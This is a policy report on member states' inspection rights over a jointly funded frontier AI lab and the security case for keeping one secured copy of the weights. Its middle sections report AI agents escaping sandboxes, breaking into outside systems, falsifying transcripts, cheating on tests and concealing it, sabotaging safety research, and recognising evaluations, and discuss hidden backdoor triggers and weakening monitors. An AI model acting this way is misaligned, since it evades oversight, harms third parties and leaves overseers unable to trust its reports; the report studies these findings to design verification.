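# Inspecting a Joint AI Lab's Models: Member States' Rights and the Case for a Single Secured Copy

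## Why members want to inspect a jointly owned model and why the lab wants one copy

A joint AI lab is one that several states fund and govern together to build frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest general ability yet reached. The idea draws on CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies built a global satellite network in the 1960s. Supporters mostly start from the premise of Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI alone, but several together can keep some freedom of choice.

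The states that fund the lab, its members, will want to check what they are paying for. The lab will want to keep people and machines away from the model, because anyone who copies one file has the model. The inspection clause of the founding treaty has to settle how much access members get. The people who draft that clause and those who judge the draft need to know what the file is and why it is so hard to share safely.

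### Weights and copies

The file holds the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers the model learns in training. A language model breaks text into short pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers. It combines those numbers with its weights by multiplication and addition, layer after layer, to produce a probability for every piece that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The chips need the weights in every round, and current methods require the weights to be unencrypted. A lab can encrypt the file in storage, but it has to decrypt the weights somewhere to run the model.

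Suppose a lab has nine members, including a host state where the lab's main computers are located. The lab has trained a model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, so the weights take up one terabyte. These numbers are illustrative, as real models vary in size and many use two bytes per parameter or less than one. For comparison, EUROPA, an open model being developed with EU backing, will have more than 400 billion parameters, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation*.

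A terabyte of weights fits on a portable drive, and a ten-gigabit-per-second network line, which is standard between data centres, can carry it in a little over 13 minutes. Running the copy takes more equipment, but not much. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so thirteen of them can hold the weights, and two ordinary servers of eight chips each could answer questions for a small group of users. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, project that a leading training run will cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. Anyone who copies the file gets the model without paying for training, which makes a jointly owned model easier to steal than a shared physical facility such as CERN's collider.

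The lab also cannot be sure of getting a copy back. Copying leaves the original in place, so the lab may never notice that a copy was made. Even if a member hands over a wiped drive, nobody can prove that it did not keep a second copy. The evidence that copies cannot be recalled comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. CFG's *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, quotes the International AI Safety Report's finding that "there is no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies". A copy in a guarded government building is not open to the public in this way, but if it leaks, it can spread just as a public download does.

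A member that holds the weights can also change them. A short round of extra training removes a model's safeguards at little cost, and CFG counts thousands of such models in free circulation. It also cites the allegation that military users adopted Meta's open models although the licence forbade it. A treaty article forbidding members to alter their copies would likewise depend on members keeping their word.

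### Joint labs in the news and on paper

As of early December 2026, no joint lab is working at the frontier. The closest is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), which Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched with the European Commission on 2 December. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's announcement, says it will be an open, non-profit research lab with more than €1 billion to start. Private partners have committed €800 million over five years, and the participating countries plan to add 100 million GPU hours of public computing a year, equivalent to about 11,400 chips running day and night.

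EFAI's legal body still needs approval, and Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations. In February, Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning*, reported that funding, location and leadership were still undecided. The starting funds would pay for roughly one leading training run at the price Abecassis and colleagues project for 2026. EFAI therefore does not begin at the frontier, though its founders want to look beyond large language models and may not need such runs.

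Whether EFAI's members will need inspection rights depends on what "open" turns out to mean. If the lab publishes all its weights, members can get a copy like anyone else. But CFG's *Frontier AI initiative*, a commentary on the earlier plans, expected the lab to do security-sensitive and dual-use research in-house and called the lab a lucrative target for espionage and theft. The weights from this research would presumably stay inside the lab, so the seven governments would have to agree on who may inspect them.

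Other recent government initiatives are not labs. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organisation, which is for cooperation and global governance, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). In September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. EUROPA will produce a model, but a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn will build it, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026).

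Several joint AI projects have been proposed. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes one extremely secure facility on neutral ground, the only one in the world that could develop advanced AI. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketches a "Frontier AI Collaborative", a public-private partnership that would acquire or develop advanced models and spread access to them. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, uses the satellite network Intelsat as its template, with weighted votes that keep the United States in the lead and supermajorities that give its allies a say. Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies to pool computing, talent and data so that they depend on neither the United States nor China. The most concrete plan is Forethought's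 *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which has a draft treaty, nine founding members under American leadership, and encrypted model weights split among the founders. The nine-member example takes its number from that plan, but its members don't represent specific countries.

### Four things a member may ask for

The risk to the weights generally rises from each of these demands to the next.

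Reports burden the lab least. Its staff write down what data they trained the model on, what their tests found and what went wrong, then send the document to the members' governments without moving the model's weights. A report can still reveal training methods, and a member that gets nothing else knows only what the lab's staff noticed and chose to write.

With black-box access, a member runs its own tests by sending inputs to the model and seeing the outputs, perhaps over a network from its own capital. This lets it catch the lab in an error or a lie. But a state that collects enough outputs can use them to train another model to reproduce much of the original's ability, a technique known as distillation. Ho and colleagues mention that companies may restrict access for this reason, and they doubt that anyone can easily protect a widely used model from imitation.

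White-box access lets a member's specialists examine or alter the weights and the model's internal activity. They might trace which internal signals lead to an answer, or retrain the model slightly to see whether a suppressed behaviour comes back. They would work on site, on machines the lab controls. They can do this without receiving the raw weights, in sandboxed environments like those CFG describes for researchers. But it is much harder to be sure that a sandbox will stop visitors backed by an intelligence service from taking the weights than to be sure it will stop academics, and each visitor is one more person close to the file.

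The last option is a national copy, a usable set of weights on the member's own territory. The member can test the model without asking anyone, adapt it, and keep running it if the host cuts the connection. If all eight members other than the host asked for a copy, the weights would be in nine jurisdictions.

The ranking is rough, because a year of unlimited black-box queries may well reveal more about the model than a supervised afternoon with its internals.

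### The case for the members

A member that is not the host has paid its share and perhaps sent some of its best researchers, but the host's police guard the buildings where the model runs, and the host's grid powers them. Abecassis and colleagues warn that when a country relies on a foreign power's frontier AI, the provider can copy sensitive data that passes through the system, degrade the service or cut it off, keep the best capabilities for itself, and build its own values into the model. If the country uses little AI instead, it falls behind states whose AI-driven cyber operations may make conventional defences obsolete. They propose a multinational partnership to avoid both problems. Yet a partnership with its main computers in one member's territory carries the same risks of dependence unless the other eight can see what the host is doing. Otherwise, they have helped to pay for a system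 that the host could use against them, and they must rely on its promise not to.

Voting rights give members limited protection. In Forethought's draft, the United States holds 52% of the votes and can carry most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as setting the model's basic aims, deploying it or releasing its weights, need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. These thresholds are a serious constraint, but only on decisions that come to a vote. A host could secretly train a variant for its own intelligence service without holding one, and members who can't inspect would have little chance of finding out. Forethought clearly worries about a similar risk, because its plan includes kill switches for the data centres, within reach of every founding member's leadership, in case the United States takes full control of the centres once the project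 succeeds.

There is also a security argument for giving members access. States that feel shut out can leave, or never join, and build their own model. Forethought lists the threat of a rival programme, an "Airbus for AGI", as one way other democracies can put pressure on the United States. Refusing all inspection to protect one set of weights could therefore lead to several sets, held by other states and less well protected.

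Members can also cite Intelsat as a precedent. Forethought recounts that Intelsat's members received free access to all inventions, technical data and information in return for their capital. A finance minister defending the country's contribution in parliament could fairly ask why an AI lab should offer less. But an Intelsat member with a satellite's blueprints still needed factories and rockets, whereas a model's weights are the finished product. A clause that promised "all technical data" in Intelsat's sense would give every member the whole model.

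### The case for a single copy

The lab prefers a single secured copy, meaning that all usable weights stay inside one guarded environment under one set of rules, even if many chips there run the model at once. If the other eight members each took a copy home, a thief would need only one of the nine and would go for the one with the weakest guards. The lab's security would then depend on its least careful member, however much the rest spent. Members would also have an incentive to underspend, because a government that skimps on protecting its copy keeps the whole saving, while the damage from a theft falls on all nine members and on many countries that never joined.

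Advocates of joint labs concede much of this. Forethought notes that involving more actors could make information security harder than in a purely American project. Hausenloy and colleagues accept that inclusion may trade off directly against security. They propose letting many states join the moratorium on outside development but few take part in the most advanced research. Ho and colleagues point out that the institution exists to give a broad coalition access to powerful AI, and it may not be able to do that without spreading dangerous technology. Members would have to understand early on that security may restrict the movement of weights, even where this reduces what they gain from joining. These arguments are hard to fault, but they rest on reasoning rather than measurement because nobody has built such an institution.

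A single copy also lets the lab reverse its decision to deploy the model. If testers discover after deployment that the model gives real help to weapons builders, the lab can stop it or repair it in one place. If eight governments abroad also held copies, the lab would have to send them a patch and ask them to install it.

Secrecy may gain the lab very little time. CFG, citing the research group Epoch AI, puts open-weight models only about three months behind the best closed ones on average. Abecassis and colleagues expect that gap to grow, because national security agencies will press developers not to publish once open models become dangerous enough. That forecast could be wrong. But even three months may matter while AI is speeding up its own development, when Forethought thinks the ability to pause for even a few months could be hugely valuable. A sensible draft would probably base how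 strictly the lab's model is guarded on how far it is ahead of what anyone can download.

Starting with one copy also makes mistakes easier to correct, because a later treaty can add national copies but can't recover any already handed out. Intelsat's founders signed interim agreements in 1964 and replaced them with definitive ones in 1973. Forethought puts the American share of the vote at 60.1% at the start, and the definitive agreements capped it at 40%. A joint lab could renegotiate its votes in the same way. It could also begin with supervised examination and add national copies in year five if the members still wanted them.

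## What members need to find out and how much access each question requires

If a treaty gives members "the right to inspect the model" without defining it, the host can offer an annual report, a member can demand the weights, and both can claim to be following the text. Drafters can prevent this dispute by listing the questions members may investigate and the minimum access needed to answer each one.

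Five questions cover most of what a member would want to know. Did the lab train the model as agreed? What dangerous things can the model do? Does it favour one member over the others? Are its safeguards sound? Who is using it, and for what? The first and last questions concern the lab's conduct, which leaves records, but somebody has to examine the model itself to answer the other three.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide AI treaty verification in a similar way. An inspector has to confirm that the declared models came from the declared training, confirm that the test results are true, and rule out undeclared computing. They also caution that an inspector can prove a model scored below a threshold even if the threshold was the wrong one.

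Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Position Paper*, divide access into what a visitor can reach (weights, code, training data, outputs), what the visitor may do with it (sample, inspect, fine-tune with a short round of extra training, modify) and who the visitor is. They doubt that these form a neat scale, because someone with access to one part can sometimes work out another, so the order in the table below is approximate.

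| Question | Least access that answers it | What can still escape notice |
|---|---|---|
| Who is using the model, and for what? | Usage logs | Use that nobody logged |
| Did the lab train the model as agreed? | Training records, accounts of chip time, sample reruns on trusted machines | A small retraining run |
| Are its safeguards sound? | Black-box tests with the safeguards on | Bypasses the testers did not find |
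| Does it openly favour one member? | Black-box tests with matched requests | Bias on subjects outside the tests |
| What dangerous things can it do? | Black-box tests with the safeguards off, then fine-tuning if the scores look too low | Abilities nobody thought to test |
| Does it secretly favour one member? | White-box study, alongside the training records | A hidden trigger that current tools miss |

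### Records and logs

A member can find out who uses the model without access to the model itself. The member needs logs showing which account sent each request, when, how much computing it used and some indication of what it was about. Logging every prompt in full would let the other eight governments read what any one member's ministries have asked. A draft agreement could instead give all members summaries by account and purpose, and let inspectors open individual records only for a stated reason.

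Even an honest lab can overlook some of its own logs. In July 2026 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company found the set in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first pass flagged, and found nothing else as serious. It discovered the gap because it was preparing records for an outsider, which is a fair argument for letting members ask for raw logs as well as summaries.

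Transcripts of a model's own reasoning are less dependable. Also in July, AI agents in a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days on site and had about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board to work with (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, and it could not rule out more skilful forgeries that it had missed. The investigators also could not question the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. A joint lab's treaty should probably require the lab to keep every model version it has run, in working order, for some years.

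A member that reads only reports by the lab's staff can check their argument but not the facts behind it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR worked from Anthropic's report alone and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it redacted nothing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well staff oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company. The division of computing would be especially useful to a member because it bears directly on whether a lab trained what it said it trained.

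*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how a lab could account for its computing. The lab registers what its chips are doing. A verifier reruns part of the registered work in a data centre that both sides trust. The lab then has to show that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

Suppose the joint lab has 100,000 chips, which provide 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If the verified work accounts for 98% of that, about 4.3 million chip-hours are left, worth perhaps $10 million and far too few to train a second frontier model. But a host that wanted a variant for its intelligence service might need only 500 chips for two days, or 24,000 chip-hours. That is about 0.01% of the total, too little for an accounting of chip use to detect. Baker and colleagues' methods don't cover such a variant, because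 they are restricted to uses of thousands of chips over several months. To catch it, members would need proof that the model in use is the one they examined, or a staff member who noticed the run.

### Black-box tests

Testers can check a model's safeguards by attacking them through the ordinary interface. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, does this regularly. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, published in December 2025, every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way. The time its testers needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold increase. A successful attack proves that the safeguards can be bypassed, but a failed one shows only that these testers didn't find a way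 in the time they had. The clause should therefore guarantee testing time and skilled testers as well as the right to test.

To learn what dangerous things the model can do, testers need its safeguards off, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. This still requires only black-box access, but it is considerably more hazardous. UK AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards and with a live internet connection, which was then standard for such tests. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables internet access by default. Nine governments running such tests from their own capitals would multiply the chances of an accident, so the most dangerous tests should be run on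 isolated machines at the lab, even though members could in principle run them remotely.

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that it has the ability but did not use it on the test. Fine-tuning helps to tell which, because a few worked examples can bring out a skill the model already has but are unlikely to teach it a difficult one from scratch. The member can do this without the weights by sending its examples to the lab, which retrains the model and lets the member query the result. Kembery and colleagues suggest developing such services because the provider can withdraw them later, which it cannot do with released weights. The retrained model may have lost its safeguards, so the lab has to guard it as closely as a version with the safeguards off.

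Asking the model is no substitute for inspecting it. Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) that all five frontier models UK AISI tested for cheating on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it.

Open favouritism is fairly easy to test for. A member sends the same request in the name of each of the nine governments and compares the answers, looking for weaker code, vaguer advice or more refusals. Secret favouritism is much harder to test for, because somebody at the lab could have trained the model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears. If the phrase is four word pieces long, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10²⁰ possibilities, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about three million years to try them all.

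### Models that recognise tests

Casper, Ezell and colleagues had already argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors who see only outputs are bad at finding rare failures and learn little about their causes. Auditors with white-box access can use a model's internal signals to find attacks and trace behaviours to their source, and can retrain the model to expose hidden abilities. The researchers also wanted auditors to see code, documentation and the developer's own test results. Much of their concern was that black-box testing is not thorough enough, which more time and more queries could partly fix. Since then, models have become good at detecting when they are being tested, and more queries do not solve that problem.

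In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had four frontier models act as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They found frequent refusals but no confirmed sabotage of safety research. In a later round, UK AISI, a state body, found that Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage at about twice the rate of Claude Opus 4.6, while Opus 4.7 did not seem to have this problem. The institute cautioned that its findings are limited because the models may recognise an evaluation and its testers can try only a limited number of scenarios.

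UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend, which a member worried about favouritism or sabotage would want to know.

If a model gets through 1,000 independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate in such trials is below about 0.3%. But the member needs to know the failure rate in real use, when nobody is testing the model. If the model's written reasoning mentions a possible test in 960 of the 1,000 trials, only the other 40 resemble ordinary use, and 40 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 7%. Even those 40 are doubtful evidence if the model can suspect a test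 without writing it down.

This is the pessimistic reading, because a model may suspect a test and still behave as it would have anyway. It is hard to tell from outside whether it does. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared after the cyber-testing incident, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they recognised they were in a test. Good behaviour in a black-box test is consistent with both explanations.

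A member can act on bad behaviour in a black-box test, but should be slow to trust good behaviour. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such conduct as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

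Members can learn more from these tests if they also see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) considered this check promising, but warned that it misses some misbehaviour and might not last. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) have since found evidence for that worry. They report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let overseers catch a misbehaving model are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The clause should still include the written reasoning in black-box access, because showing it to inspectors, rather than the public, does the lab little harm, but members should not rely on it heavily.

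### White-box study

White-box inspectors can look for suspicion that a model never puts into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for this, built at Anthropic. A model represents its intermediate results as long lists of numbers, called activations. One copy of the model learns to describe such a list in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so the description has to carry much of the information in the numbers. However, nothing in the training directly rewards the description for being accurate as a human would read it.

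Anthropic used the tool on Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model believed it was in a test and did not say so. *The Safety Tests Are Breaking*, a newsletter article, reports signs of unspoken suspicion in 16% of safety tests and 26% of coding benchmarks, but in less than 1% of normal use. A member with only black-box access would not have seen these signs.

The same research comes closest to providing evidence on secret favouritism. AI agents with the tool did better than those without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing the training data. But researchers had planted the flaw, and they were not trying to defeat every tool an inspector might use, whereas a state that wanted to hide a loyalty in the model presumably would.

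White-box study also hasn't settled how much test awareness changes a model's behavior. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with white-box tools review audit transcripts and a judge score them. In 43% of the transcripts, the readouts linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of the effect's size or direction. Inspectors allowed to alter activations as well as read them could try to find out by damping the signal for test awareness and checking whether the model behaves worse. That is a good reason to include the power to alter activations in the clause.

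The developers of these tools acknowledge their limits. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes for the Anthropic team that concern about black-box methods makes white-box monitoring more urgent. One reason is that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. But Lindsey adds that the team's tools for reading model internals are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A Google DeepMind team had already given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering models, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

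UK AISI's 96% figure means that members cannot trust a model just because it passes black-box tests, but Lindsey's caution means that they cannot simply replace those tests with an examination of the model's internals. At present, white-box access is best used to check the black-box results, above all whether the model suspected it was being tested and whether that changed what it did. The clause should grant both kinds of access, and let members fall back on training records for what neither can show.

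White-box work also gives the lab more weights to guard. The tool that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built starts from two copies of the model under study, and these extra weights would have to stay inside the single secured environment, perhaps in an inspection room or a secure enclave (a sealed part of a computer that hides its contents from the machine's operator).

### How much openness a deal can bear

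Arms control has long faced this conflict. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2020) ask why rivals seldom agree to arm less, even though arming is expensive and they should often gain from such a deal. They attribute this to monitoring. Each side must see enough of the other's forces to catch cheating, but what its inspectors see may also help it to attack. If *c* is the least openness that exposes cheating and *s* is the most that the inspected side can safely allow, a deal is possible only if *c* is no greater than *s*.

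The idea has been tested on Iraq's weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In Iraq, inspectors with enough access to confirm disarmament could also learn things useful to a government that wanted to strike the regime, so more openness would have made the inspections more convincing but also put the regime at greater risk.

In a joint lab, the inspector part-owns the model, which removes most of the difficulty for some questions. A co-owner has a good claim to know how capable the model is and where it fails, whereas a state with missiles wants to hide their number and weaknesses from inspectors. Test results and summary logs reveal little that the lab has a right to withhold from members, so *s* is high. Full logs are an exception because they may expose what another member is working on.

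The conflict is worse for weights than in arms control, because an inspector who steals the weights has the model itself, while one who counts warheads learns only how many there are. Shared ownership also distorts incentives, as it does for security spending. In Coe and Vaynman's account, the inspected state weighs a risk to itself. Here, a member that asks for deeper access gets the whole benefit of its own inspection but bears only a share of the damage from a leak. Each member acting alone will therefore tend to ask for more access than the nine would choose together.

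Sharing ownership of a lab does not end rivalries between its members. Ho and colleagues expect adequate monitoring to be very difficult across major geopolitical divides, and more feasible when the competition is smaller in scale. A lab run by allies starts with an advantage in monitoring, but could lose it if a member leaves or changes sides.

The trade-off carries over, but *c* and *s* differ from one question to the next. A single right to inspect would force members to settle on one level of openness. The host would probably refuse a level high enough to uncover a secret loyalty, and a level it would accept could leave the loyalty hidden. With separate rights, members can agree on logs and black-box tests at once and keep negotiating over white-box study. Technology may raise *s* by letting inspectors get an answer without seeing the information it is based on, but most of it needs years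 of work. Scher and Thiergart suggest that physical access can often stand in for the missing technology, though in a joint lab this has the drawback of putting more people near the weights.

### Whether any question needs a national copy

None of the five questions requires members to have their own copy of the weights. The logs and training records are at the lab, and the weights don't come with a record of how the lab produced them. Members can run black-box tests and fine-tuning on the lab's machines, and their specialists can do white-box work there under supervision.

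The strongest argument for letting a member keep a copy at home is that it can keep its tests secret. A member that wants to know whether the model can help design a particular weapon may have to ask questions that are classified under its own laws, and it will not want the host's staff to read them. Inspection rooms could meet most of that need if the lab agreed not to record the questions. Otherwise, the member would have to use less sensitive questions and accept a less precise answer.

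A member that studied its own national copy of the weights would still need proof of which model the host was running, because the host could be using a retrained version. Copies would also make it harder to know who uses the model and for what. According to Scher and Thiergart, the most promising way to monitor use is to stop the weights from leaving a data centre and watch that data centre closely. With copies in nine countries, every member would have to trust logs from nine sites, eight of them under another government's control.

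A national copy does give a member independence from the host. A member that wants a copy for that reason is asking for security of supply, and it should have to defend the request on those grounds, outside the inspection clause.

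## How much each extra copy adds to the risk of theft

A member that wants a national copy as insurance against the host is asking the other eight to accept a higher risk of theft. To judge the request, they need to know how much the extra copy would raise that risk, and whether a determined state could get most of the model's value without stealing a copy.

### What counts as one copy

A lab that runs a model stores its weights in several places. The illustrative one-terabyte model needs two ordinary servers of eight chips each to answer questions. If the joint lab used all 100,000 of its chips this way, it would hold 6,250 sets of the weights in memory at once. It would also keep encrypted backups, because a fire that destroyed the only file would waste a training run worth a billion dollars or more.

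Those 6,250 sets share the same fence, guards, network and administrators. A thief who reaches one set doesn't need the others, so each additional set adds very little risk. An encrypted backup elsewhere also adds little, as long as the decryption key stays at the lab. The risk rises with the number of separately guarded places that hold usable weights, each with its own staff, locks and software, because a thief who fails at one can try another.

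By that count, companies probably run several copies already. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists models that customers can use through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as Anthropic's own platform. American officials with security clearances use a version called Claude Gov in two other Amazon clouds, for secret and top-secret work, and Anthropic did not monitor what they did with it. This is the closest current equivalent to a national copy. If a joint lab made such an arrangement for one member, it would find it hard to refuse the others.

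*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) draws the boundary more tightly. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from frontier labs. It puts every system that directly touches the weights for training, answering questions or studying the model's internals inside a "weight enclave" in a single facility. A wider network, cut off from the internet, can connect the enclave to guarded offices elsewhere. Members could therefore have terminals in their own capitals without copies of the weights, although the drafters are unsure whether anyone can secure long-distance links against a capable state.

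### How well labs protect weights today

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, advises AI companies to centralise all copies of their weights on a limited number of monitored systems with strict access controls. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies for the report.

The researchers list 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff and military takeover. One is to find an additional, less secure copy, so that the thief doesn't have to defeat the main defences. Attackers have already used the vast majority of the 38 methods, though mostly against targets other than AI labs.

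RAND's five security levels describe which attackers a lab can keep out. SL1 stops amateurs, and SL2 stops professionals looking for an easy target. SL3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 the routine operations of the most capable states, and SL5 those states' top-priority operations. Thiergart and colleagues compare an SL5 attacker to 1,000 experts who work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND's experts agreed fairly well on what lesser attackers can do but much less on states, which are the attackers a joint lab has most reason to fear.

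Today's frontier labs are well short of SL5. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, puts them at roughly SL3. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's account of the company's most recent risk assessment, says that Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states with previously unknown exploits. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can currently stop those attackers. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions a more mundane gap, which is that weights are sometimes still kept on researchers' laptops.

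Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security of roughly SL4 for the whole industry once models can automate AI research, but the company does not promise to reach that level alone, partly because of competition. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. A lab funded by nine governments doesn't have to win customers, so it has less of an excuse for not reaching SL4 alone, though it would still hire from the same pool of engineers and buy the same chips as those companies.

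Each national copy would be exposed to every outsider who wanted it, even if the nine members were no threat to one another. Members might quote the same policy in favour of national copies, because it suggests that developers bound by a credible, enforced safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. They could claim that their shared treaty puts them in that position.

### A data centre built to keep states out

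RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes a purpose-built SL5 facility for running a trained model. The design separates the part of the system that handles users' requests from the part that holds the weights, so breaking into the first does not by itself give access to the second. Data pass between parts through data diodes, hardware that physically lets signals travel in only one direction. Requests can go in through one diode and answers come out through another. Engineers use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification, for the most critical components and for the protocols that govern each crossing. These proofs are feasible because the components are small and have few features. RAND believes a lab could build such a centre today with proven technology.

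A diode that lets answers out could also let out weights disguised as answers. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want hardware that caps how much data can leave the enclave per second. If the joint lab set the cap so that its terabyte of weights would take a year to leak, about 32 kilobytes could leave each second, or some 8,000 word pieces at four bytes each. At fifty word pieces a second per user, the lab could serve about 160 people at a time. With a ten-year cap, it could serve about 16. Nine governments would want far more capacity, so the lab would have to loosen the cap and rely more on detecting leaks in progress, or process more of the model's output inside the enclave and send out only results.

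RAND lists limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access as other drawbacks of the design, and recommends such centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than for general use. A ministry could not let the model browse the web or work freely in the ministry's systems, as companies now do with AI agents. Inspectors could not bring in a new tool and run it the same day.

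Another limitation is that the design is for running models, while a lab also has to train them, and training software changes constantly. The joint lab would need either a second guarded environment for training or one facility for both under something like the SL5 standard. Thiergart and colleagues' task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and its draft focuses on what takes years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. The guideline on threats to AI data centres from NIST, the American standards agency, is still a draft.

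The loss of connectivity may be unavoidable. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, says in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) that nobody knows how to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that attackers can't extract its weights. RAND's newer design mostly avoids the problem by giving up the connection. Nine members could probably afford one such site between them, but it is much less likely that every member would build its own, staff it properly and accept its restrictions.

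### The arithmetic of several sites

Nobody has measured how often thieves succeed against a well-guarded AI site, so the percentages here are assumptions that show how risks combine. If each of *n* sites has a chance *p* of having its weights stolen in a given year, and the sites' risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft that year is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 2%, nine sites have a 16.6% chance of at least one theft.

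| Arrangement | At least one theft in a year | In five years |
|---|---|---|
| One site at 2% | 2% | 9.6% |
| Nine sites at 2% | 16.6% | 59.7% |
| Eight sites at 2%, one at 10% | 23.4% | 73.7% |
| Eight sites at 1%, one at 10% | 17.0% | 60.5% |
| Nine sites at 2%, half of it from flaws they all share | 9.6% | 39.5% |

One careless member at 10% adds about as much risk as five careful members at 2% each. If the careless member cut its risk to 2%, the total yearly risk would fall from 23.4% to 16.6%. If the eight careful members each halved their risk instead, the total would fall only to 17.0%.

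The formula treats thefts like accidents, but thieves choose their targets. If a thief can mount only one operation a year and all nine sites are equally secure, the chance of theft stays at 2%. If one site's risk is 10%, the thief chooses that site, and the chance of theft is 10% however well the other eight guard their copies. But the states most likely to want the model can attack several sites at once. RAND cites press reports that American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011.

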